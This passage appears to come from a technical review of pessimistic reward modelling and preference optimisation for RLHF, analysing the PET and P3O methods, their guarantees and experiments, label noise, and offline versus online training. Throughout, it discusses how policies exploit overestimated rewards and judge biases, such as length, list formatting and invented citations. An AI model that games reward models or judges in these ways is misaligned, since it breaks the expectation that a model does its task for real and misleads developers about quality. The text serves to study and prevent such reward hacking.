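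Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, finish the adversarial phase before they train the policy. Their method, PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), starts from an ordinary reward model and solves

minimise over r: A(π_r, r) + λ · L(r),

where L is the usual data-fit loss. The opponent π_r is best-of-k sampling from a fixed language model, with r as the scorer. No other way of choosing among the same k responses can earn a higher score under r. The opponent is therefore always at its best reply, with no training at all, and this removes the main source of instability.

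Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts and labelled comparisons.
2. For each prompt, sample k responses and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
3. Sample one response from the reference policy.
4. Adjust the reward model to lower the score of the kept response relative to the reference response, while still fitting the labels.

PPO then trains the language model using the finished reward model. Xu and colleagues argue that this step needs no KL penalty, because the reward model is already pessimistic. They see a KL penalty as a blunt form of pessimism that also rules out good policies far from the reference.

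Their theorem compares the final best-of-k policy with any other best-of-k policy that the data cover. With rewards between −R and R, the loss is at most a constant times

(1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · √(log(N/δ) / n),

where C is a coverage coefficient like FREEHAND's and N the number of reward functions. One step of the proof needs a further condition. It treats the final reward model as the worst one for the final policy. But in PET the critic moves first, and its reward model minimises the objective on the understanding that the policy will adapt. The two descriptions agree if the order of moves makes no difference, which is the condition behind RPO's derivation and the one that Huang and colleagues' counterexample breaks. Xu and colleagues do not list it among their assumptions.

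The theorem also does not cover PPO. Best-of-64 sampling moves a policy by a KL divergence of at most 3.2 from the reference, so PET's reward model is trained only on responses from policies that close to it. The PPO policy in the experiment ended at a divergence of 114. For a summary of 50 tokens, that means each token is on average about ten times likelier under the trained policy than under the reference. Only experiments can show whether the reward model is still pessimistic that far from the reference.

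### How far does the judge support the claim?

Xu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1 billion parameters on the TL;DR summarisation data, with λ = 10 and k = 64. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, judged whether each summary was better than a human-written one. The starting model won 25.6% of these comparisons.

| Optimisation | Ordinary reward | PET reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
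| Best of 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| Best of 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| Best of 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 40.2% | 36.0% |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 7.2% | 40.8% |

The last row is the best evidence for PET. Without a KL penalty, PPO ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward, and PET prevented this. PET apparently changed the reward model only slightly, since it used one pass through the data with a learning rate a hundred times lower than PPO's, and the resulting model fitted the labels about as well as the original. This is what one would expect if the labels don't determine the rewards of unusual responses, because the critic can then lower those rewards without contradicting any label.

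The best-of-k rows are harder to interpret. The ordinary reward's win rate keeps rising from 16 to 128 candidates, so over-optimisation hasn't set in, and PET's lead must have another cause. It may be the sampling temperature, which controls how random the text is. The same model generated the k candidates at temperature 0.7 and the reference responses at 0.1, so the critic may have learned to penalise the flaws of more random text.

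PET also gains little over standard practice. Averaged over two random seeds, PPO on the PET reward won 41.4% of comparisons with human summaries, and ordinary PPO with a KL penalty won 40.5%. In direct comparisons, the PET policy won 57% of the time against ordinary PPO, 55% against χPO and 51% against DPO.

These results therefore don't fully support the claim that PET prevents reward hacking. The only judge of the summaries was a language model, which may have known biases such as favouring longer answers. A policy that has moved so far from its starting point could have found a style that scores well with the judge but that people dislike. Xu and colleagues report neither human judgements nor the length of the summaries. They also give only the final scores, which would not reveal a decline late in training like those in Gao and colleagues' curves.

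The second task, continuing film reviews from the IMDB dataset in a positive tone, avoids the problem of the judge. One classifier both labels the training comparisons and scores the results, so the true reward is known. PET scored 98.3 in the main run, ahead of DPO at 95.0. With a second seed, its average fell to 96.1, which implies a score of 93.9 in that run, below DPO's. The true reward also measures only sentiment, so a model could get a perfect score with repetitive or meaningless praise.

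### Preferences that no reward can fit

APPO and PET both assume that every response has a reward and that judges choose between two responses according to the difference in their rewards. A group of judges can break this assumption even if each judge is consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank three responses, from best to worst, as a, b, c, another third as b, c, a, and the rest as c, a, b. Then two-thirds of the judges prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a.

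If every pair appears equally often in the data, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% split for each pair. The error is larger if the data contain only the pairs a–b and b–c. The fit then puts a above b and b above c by 0.69 points each, so it predicts that 80% of judges prefer a to c, when the true figure is 33%. More labels on the same pairs would not correct this error, and neither would a critic that has to fit them with a reward function.

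In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the reward model with a *preference model*, p(y, y′), which gives the probability that a judge prefers response y to response y′. It can represent a cycle because it assigns each pair its own probability. For two policies, p(π, π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′.

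When preferences form a cycle, no single response is best. In this example, a policy that always writes *a* would lose to *c* two times out of three. The goal is therefore again an equilibrium policy, which here writes each response a third of the time.

### Why covering one good policy is no longer enough

A simplified example shows why single-policy coverage isn't enough for general preferences, as Huang and colleagues prove. The reference policy writes a and b half the time each and never writes c, and the true preferences are one of these two sets:

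| Comparison | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 50% | 50% |
| a beats c | 75% | 0% |
| b beats c | 0% | 75% |

In case 1, the best policy always writes a, and in case 2 it always writes b. The data cover both policies well, since each requires only doubling one response's probability. But the data compare only a with b, and those comparisons look the same in both cases. The safest choice is to write all three responses equally often, and even then some response beats the policy 58% of the time. Every other choice does worse in at least one case, and more data don't help.

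A reward function would make this impossible. If a and b tie, they have the same reward, so c has to do equally well against both. Under general preferences, nothing links the two comparisons, and the learner would have to see c compared with at least one of the others. Unilateral coverage provides this extra information in the bounds of Zhang and colleagues.

### How pessimism can favour an unseen response

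When the data lack such comparisons, the obvious pessimistic method can do something strange. Let P be the set of preference models that fit the labels well. Leaving out KL penalties, the method would be

maximise over π: min over π′ and over p in P: p(π, π′).

Gupta and colleagues apply this to a case in which response *a* always beats response *b* and nothing is known about response *c*. The table shows two policies' worst-case chances of winning against each response.

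| Policy | Against a | Against b | Against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Half a, half c | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The policy in the second row has the better worst case, 25% instead of 0%. The pessimistic solution therefore writes c half the time, although nobody has judged c. If people always prefer a to c, this policy loses 75% of comparisons against the obvious policy, which always writes a.

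Under a worst-case reward model, an unseen response gets a low score, so the policy avoids it. In the preference game, the opponent can also generate the unseen response, and in the worst case, that response beats every other. The policy can avoid losing to it only by generating the same response, which results in a tie.

The remedy is to restrict the opponent to policies that the data cover. A policy counts as covered if preference models that agree on the data also agree on its responses. More precisely, for any two covered policies and any two models in P, the mean squared difference between the models' predictions on the policies' responses is at most C times their mean squared difference on the data. All policies that give each response at most √C times its probability under the data-collecting policy meet this condition.

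In the example, the opponent may then write only a and b, and the best policy always writes a. In general, this *restricted equilibrium* has the following guarantee against every covered policy π:

p*(π̂, π) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(C · ε),

where p* is the true preference function and ε limits how much the models in P disagree on an average pair from the data. The proof resembles FREEHAND's. The learner could have chosen an equilibrium among the covered policies, whose worst case can't be far below one half, and the true preferences are never worse for the chosen policy than its own worst case.

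The bound is useful only when ε is very small. With C = 4, which allows a policy to double each probability, the bound guarantees a win rate of only 10% when the average disagreement is one percentage point. It guarantees 46% only if the disagreement is a hundred times smaller.

The result doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because its target is lower. In their setting the learner has to withstand every opponent, including one that writes c. In the two-case example above, any mixture of a and b qualifies as a restricted equilibrium, even always writing b, which loses to c every time in case 1. The lower target seems reasonable for language models, since no dataset could compare a policy's responses with every possible text.

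### The P3O algorithm

Neither P nor the set of covered policies is easy to compute for a neural network. The practical algorithm, P3O (pessimistic preference-based policy optimisation), replaces both with penalties:

policy: maximise over π: p(π, π_opp) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

preference model: minimise over p: p(π, π_opp) + λ · KL_data(p_fit ‖ p).

Here p_fit is the ordinary preference model fitted to the labels, and KL_data is its average divergence from p on pairs of responses from the data-collecting policy. (The paper prints the λ term with a minus sign, which would reward p for departing from the labels, but its description matches a plus sign.) The opponent, π_opp, blends the data-collecting policy with a moving average of the trained policy's past versions.

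Training starts with π = π_ref and p = p_fit. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample responses from the policy and the opponent, and adjust the policy to win more often under the current p.
2. Adjust p so that the policy wins less often, while staying close to p_fit on the data.
3. Update the moving average.

PRPO, the reward-based variant, uses the same loop but computes p from a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. Its critic lowers the policy's chance of winning instead of its reward. This chance can't fall below zero, so lowering a bad response's score further has almost no effect on it. SPAC's original loss lacked such a limit and had no minimum.

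The guarantee for the restricted equilibrium doesn't apply to this algorithm, because a penalty only approximates the restriction on the opponent. The derivation also replaces an exact expression for the opponent's best reply with an upper bound. Pessimism needs a lower bound, and with an upper bound the policy maximises a value that may be too high. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the two optimisation problems aren't equivalent.

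### Experiments with P3O and PRPO

Gupta and colleagues first solved the exact objective by brute force for problems with three responses, one of which appears in the data 0% to 20% of the time. Giving the data-collecting policy a 10% weight in the opponent's penalty worked consistently well when the rare response was worse than the others, especially when it was almost absent from the data. When the rare response was the best, methods without pessimism could do better with even a little data.

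The language-model experiments used two tasks. On TL;DR, a T5 model with 770 million parameters learned to write summaries, and the preference and reward models had 3 billion parameters. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, all the models were PaLM models with 8 billion parameters. The baselines were DPO, REINFORCE (a simple policy-gradient method that maximises a fixed reward) and Nash-EMA, which plays the game between policies using a fixed preference model. The comparison with Nash-EMA is the most informative because it comes closest to removing only the adversary.

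Gemini 1.5 Flash compared each policy's responses with the reference policy's. On summarisation, P3O and PRPO reached higher win rates than all three baselines and kept them as training continued, while DPO's fell substantially. P3O did better than PRPO. The researchers tuned each method for its best result, using strong KL penalties for DPO and REINFORCE, so the comparison is fairer than if every method had used the same β.

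Nash-EMA did about as well as the pessimistic methods on helpfulness, and the judge preferred its answers in direct comparisons. But the answers from Nash-EMA and REINFORCE were 40–50% longer than those from P3O and PRPO. REINFORCE formatted nearly every answer as a list, and Nash-EMA did so for more than half. When the researchers asked the judge to favor answers that were both helpful and concise, P3O and PRPO won by a wide margin.

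This reversal shows that the result depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Telling the judge to favour concise answers helps the methods already known to write shorter ones, so the result can't show which answers people would prefer. The lengths and formats are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a judge. On summarisation, P3O and PRPO settled at about the length of the preferred summaries in the data, while all three baselines wrote much longer ones.

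REINFORCE's summaries became too long even though its policy had a lower KL divergence from the reference policy than P3O's and PRPO's. This and PET's result at a divergence of 114 suggest that distance from the reference policy is a poor measure of over-optimisation.

The language-model experiments left out the data-collecting policy's share of the opponent because that policy was already similar to the reference policy. The ordinary KL penalty therefore keeps the opponent close to the data. This simplification is sensible, but it means only the three-response problems tested the restriction separately.

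### What else can the follower control?

Other methods are also described as Stackelberg games, but their follower chooses something else. The earlier three-response example can test whether such a method is pessimistic about missing data. The only label prefers a to b and leaves out c, so a method passes if its game penalizes the policy for writing c. APPO, PET and PRPO pass because their critics can lower c's reward without fitting the label any worse. P3O also passes, as long as its opponent stays close to the data.

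In *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization* (2025), the follower chooses the least favourable preference distribution within a fixed distance of the observed one. The practical algorithm does this by reweighting the comparisons. A robust version of DPO presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026 also lets an adversary choose the preference distribution. This protects against labels that are wrong or unrepresentative. But if the follower can only reweight or alter comparisons between a and b, the DPO loss doesn't contain the probability of c, so it doesn't penalize the policy for writing c. *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization* also has the model generate and label new comparisons. These can include c, but the label then comes from the same model whose judgement of c is in doubt.

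In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, the follower is a second policy that answers after the leader. In the cycle above, whatever the leader writes, the follower can find a response that two-thirds of judges prefer to it. The method therefore suits cyclic preferences, but both policies take the preference model as given. If that model overrates c, both learn to write it, so the method resembles pessimism only in the form of the game.

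Formenti and colleagues search for comparisons that divide an ensemble of models. This search concerns missing data, since the models should disagree about response c unless they all share the same error. But it identifies c as a response worth labeling, whereas pessimism assumes the worst about c because no new label will come.

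## How strong should pessimism be, and how can one tell that it works?

With too little pessimism, the policy can still exploit overestimated rewards, and with too much it does little more than imitate the reference policy. The best strength depends on how well the data cover the best policy, which nobody can measure without judging responses outside the data.

### Choosing λ

In SPAC's error bound, one term is proportional to 1/λ and another to λ, and the best λ makes them equal. If λ is k times too large or too small, their sum is multiplied by (k + 1/k)/2. An error of a factor of two therefore raises the sum by only 25%, but an error of a factor of ten makes it about five times as large. Errors that large are easy to make because the best λ is proportional to the coverage coefficient C, which is unknown.

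Developers usually choose settings with held-out comparisons, but these mostly measure the harm pessimism does. Held-out loss rises if the critic distorts the gap between two well-covered responses, but it stays the same if the critic lowers the reward of an unseen response, whether or not that reward was too high. Choosing λ by held-out loss therefore tends to favour weak pessimism.

The papers on adversarial critics mostly avoid this problem. Cheng and colleagues picked λ by testing policies in the simulator, and Ji and colleagues fixed it at 1.

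The closest experiment on strength concerns reward models trained to resist tampering. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) altered responses by misspelling words, swapping tokens or inserting unrelated sentences, and penalised the reward model when an altered response outscored the original. They chose a medium strength for each kind of alteration by held-out loss, then also tried stronger settings. The strongest combined model fitted held-out comparisons worse than an ordinary reward model, but a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained on it beat one trained on the ordinary model by 46.5% to 42.5% at one KL penalty and by 45.8% to 38.9% at another, according to an AI judge. That policy did about as well as one trained with the medium setting. Someone choosing by held-out loss alone would therefore have rejected a setting that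 improved the policy. The alterations didn't respond to the policy as a critic does, so the result applies to λ only by analogy.

A few hundred new judgements, used only to choose among finished policies, would be a better guide. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is 2.5 points. The winner's curse applies here too. If ten settings are equally good and each is tested on its own 400 comparisons, the highest observed win rate will overstate the true one by about 3.8 points on average, so the chosen policy needs a separate final test.

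### What pessimism cannot repair

The guarantees for reward-based critics assume that the true reward generated the labels. Random labeling mistakes violate this assumption mildly. If a fraction ρ of labels flip at random, a true preference of P appears as ρ + (1 − 2ρ)P. Flipping 10% of labels therefore turns a 75% preference into 70% and shrinks the fitted reward gap from 1.10 to 0.85. The better response stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

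Consistent mistakes by raters can reverse the order. Suppose three-quarters of raters prefer a to b, but b is really better by 1.10 points. The data-fit loss of the true reward is then 0.55 higher than that of the best-fitting reward, however many labels there are. The proof that the policy can't fall far below the reference therefore no longer works. In the earlier game, the policy ends up 0.55 points below the reference at λ = 5 and 0.13 below at λ = 1, where pessimism is stronger. The damage is smaller at λ = 1 only because the policy learns less from the labels.

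*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares the two kinds of mistake on Anthropic's dialogue data, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Dr.DPO is a variant of DPO built to tolerate noisy labels, and GAPO is the paper's own method. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each method's implied reward ranks correctly.

| Flipped labels | DPO | Dr.DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
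| 10%, at random | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 |
| 10%, depending on length | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 40%, at random | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 |
| 40%, depending on length | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

When 40% of the labels were flipped in a length-dependent way, Dr.DPO was wrong more often than right. None of these methods uses a critic, but fitting one to the same labels would not reveal which labels were wrong.

A critic is also limited by its class of reward functions. Suppose its reward can depend only on whether an answer cites a source, and in the data, accurate answers with citations beat inaccurate answers without them. An answer with an invented citation gets the same reward as an accurate answer with a real one. The critic can't lower that reward without contradicting the labels, so the policy can invent citations without penalty, although no such answer appears in the data.

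A very large class causes the opposite problem. If it contains every bounded function, the critic can give the lowest reward to any unseen response, even one that differs from a good answer only by a comma. The choice of network therefore affects the strength of pessimism as much as λ does, but is harder to adjust.

Finally, pessimism can't find good responses that are missing from the data. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes offline preference training as mostly reweighting behaviour the model already has. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that good responses missing from the data provide no gradient signal, and argues that online methods such as PPO avoid this problem by generating their own responses. This helps only if the new responses are judged reliably, and a fixed reward model may not do that.

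### Good results from wrong rewards

A pessimistic method can also do well for reasons unrelated to the reward it was given. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on simulated robot tasks, using five offline algorithms that included ATAC and PSPI. They replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On the hopper task, in which a one-legged robot must move forward without falling, ATAC often still beat both the policy that collected the data and a policy trained to imitate that data. Sometimes it did better than when it was trained on the true rewards.

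Part of the explanation is how the data were recorded. Recording stops when the robot falls, so longer recordings show better behaviour, and a pessimistic learner assigns a low value to anything beyond the recorded data. Suppose all recorded rewards are zero, each step outside the data has a reward of −1, and each step counts 10% less than the one before. A policy that falls after 10 steps then has a value of −3.5, and one that falls after 50 steps has a value of −0.05. The learner therefore keeps the robot upright, even though the rewards contain no information about falling.

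Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it is given, subject to staying within the data in the long run. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the reward hardly affects how well the algorithm performs.

The effect weakened when the data lacked this helpful bias. On halfcheetah, where all recordings have the same length, the wrong rewards usually did no better than imitation. When the data came from a mixture of policies, there were several ways to stay within it, some of them poor, and the true rewards generally gave better results. Wrong rewards cannot succeed in this way on Kang and Oh's datasets for APPO.

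The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, because each episode ends after a single response and the policy can't benefit from surviving longer. Pessimism still keeps the policy close to the responses in the data, which may be better than the model's own. SPIN, which uses no preference labels, achieved more than half of SPAC's benchmark gain.

### Three tests

Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a standard check. They measure a dataset's helpful bias as J*/(J* − J_wrong), where J* is an estimate of the best possible return and J_wrong is the lowest return from training on zero, random or negated rewards. If J* is 100 and J_wrong is 80, the score is 5. If J_wrong is 0, the score is 1, and the data alone do not guarantee a return above 0. Similar checks are possible for preference data.

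An imitation baseline trains the starting model on the same responses for the same number of updates, without a critic. It can imitate both responses in each pair, which uses no preference labels, or only the preferred ones, which uses the labels just as a filter. Unless the pessimistic method beats both versions, its gain may come from the quality of the responses.

**Shuffled labels.** Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs removes the information in the labels and leaves everything else unchanged. Any gain that remains must come from the responses or the extra training. Reversing every label is a stricter test, because a method that learns from the labels should then get worse.

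*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports a similar control for training on responses weighted by human preference. The researchers randomly reassigned the weights among responses to the same prompt, ten times for each of four combinations of model and dataset. In every combination, the real weights raised the model's preference margin more than any of the ten reassignments did. If the weights carried no information and the four combinations were independent, the chance of this would be (1/11)⁴, or about one in 15,000.

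*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that raising the share of randomly flipped preference labels from 10% to 30% lowered DPO's win rate against a model trained with DPO on clean labels from 45.9% to 34.5%. Ordinary DPO therefore does depend on the labels. Neither experiment included an adversarial critic, so how much SPAC or PET depends on the labels remains unknown.

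At regular checkpoints, one can compare the critic's prediction of how often the policy beats the reference policy with the win rate that independent judges find. Win rates are a practical substitute for average rewards, which the guarantees concern but people can't report directly. A prediction of 58% is suitably pessimistic if judges find 62%, but too high if they find 50%. If the prediction stays far below the judges' rate and the policy barely moves, pessimism is probably too strong.

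Evaluation should cover the whole curve because a final score can hide an earlier peak. The judge should also be independent of the model that labelled the training data, or both may be biased toward longer answers. With Gao and colleagues' gold-model design, the test takes few resources.

### Does offline caution make later training worse?

Some developers follow offline training with online training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious offline policy is a risky starting point for this second stage. They trained Qwen3-14B on UltraFeedback using DPO with three values of β, the strength of the KL penalty. They then trained each policy on GSM8K mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward and measuring true quality by the share of correct answers.

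Sahoo and colleagues measured damage by dividing the learned reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then adding up the amounts by which the scaled reward exceeded the scaled accuracy. The cumulative damage rose from 31.1 at β = 0.310 to 43.0 at β = 1.000 and 145.8 at β = 2.379. They suggest that a strong penalty makes responses less varied and that online training then exploits disagreement among the reward models more quickly.

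This is weak evidence about pessimism in the sense used here. The experiment has no critic, and β limits how far the policy moves but does not lower any reward estimate. The same β also set the penalty's strength in the online stage, so the offline stage may not have caused the difference.

The reported significance (p < 0.05) is also impossible with three points. Three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six.

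The proposed explanation also conflicts with the paper's own proof sketch. The paper states that entropy, a measure of how varied the output is, falls as β rises, but the sketch implies that it rises. The earlier example with two responses agrees with the sketch, since a larger β moved the policy back towards an even split. The measured entropies were nearly identical, between 0.81 and 0.82.

The damage measure may also have distorted the comparison. In the run with the smallest β, the difference between the two scaled rewards fell as low as −3 million. This would happen if the starting accuracy in that run was zero, because the formula then divides by about 10⁻⁷, and an accuracy of 36% becomes a scaled reward of 3 million. The damage measure counts negative differences as zero, so almost any correct answer would have reduced the measured damage at that step to zero.

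Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three values of β and one family of models. A more convincing test would vary only the offline stage, keep the online penalty fixed and repeat each run with several random seeds.

### Pessimism or fresh labels?

Pessimism can steer the policy away from an over-estimated reward but can't correct the estimate, as new labels can. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, quantify the benefit of new labels for Bradley-Terry labels and policies that are linear in known features. They measure error as the distance between the learned policy and the best KL-penalised policy. In the worst case, no method that uses only comparisons of the reference policy's responses, pessimistic or not, can reduce this error faster than √(C/n), where C measures how poorly the reference policy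 covers the target.

In the online version, each new policy generates responses, an annotator labels them, and DPO updates the policy. If each round has enough comparisons, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, because each better policy produces more informative data. Leaving out constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 · C comparisons offline and 4.6 · C online. But each round still needs about C comparisons, so a good response that the reference policy almost never generates takes many comparisons to find, even online.

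Kim and colleagues also compared offline and online DPO using 8-billion-parameter Llama models, as did *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

| Test | Starting model | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 accuracy (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 47.4% | 53.7% | 58.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 27.3% | 53.2% | 83.1% |
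| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (Kim and colleagues) | 32.0% | 41.3% | 45.4% |

The responses could come from an older version of the policy. Lanchantin and colleagues got 58.9% on MATH-500 when they updated the model that wrote the responses only once every 100 training steps. In a summarisation test by Kim and colleagues, offline DPO stopped improving early and then declined, while online DPO improved over five rounds.

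None of the new labels in these experiments came from people. A program checked the mathematics answers, so those labels were almost always right. Fixed reward models labelled the chat responses, and a policy can exploit such models. Lanchantin and colleagues saw responses grow longer as the policy exploited their reward model's bias towards length, and they corrected for length when choosing checkpoints. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI annotator's labels can lead to overfitting. The large chat gains therefore don't show what the same number of human labels would achieve. Neither paper tested a pessimistic offline method, so it is unclear how much of the gap a critic could close.

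*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf and Kirk, 2025) studied retraining the reward model on updated feedback. In the AlpacaFarm benchmark, over-optimisation tended to decrease from one round to the next, though performance gains also shrank. Pessimism could still be useful within each round, because the reward model stays fixed until the next labels arrive.
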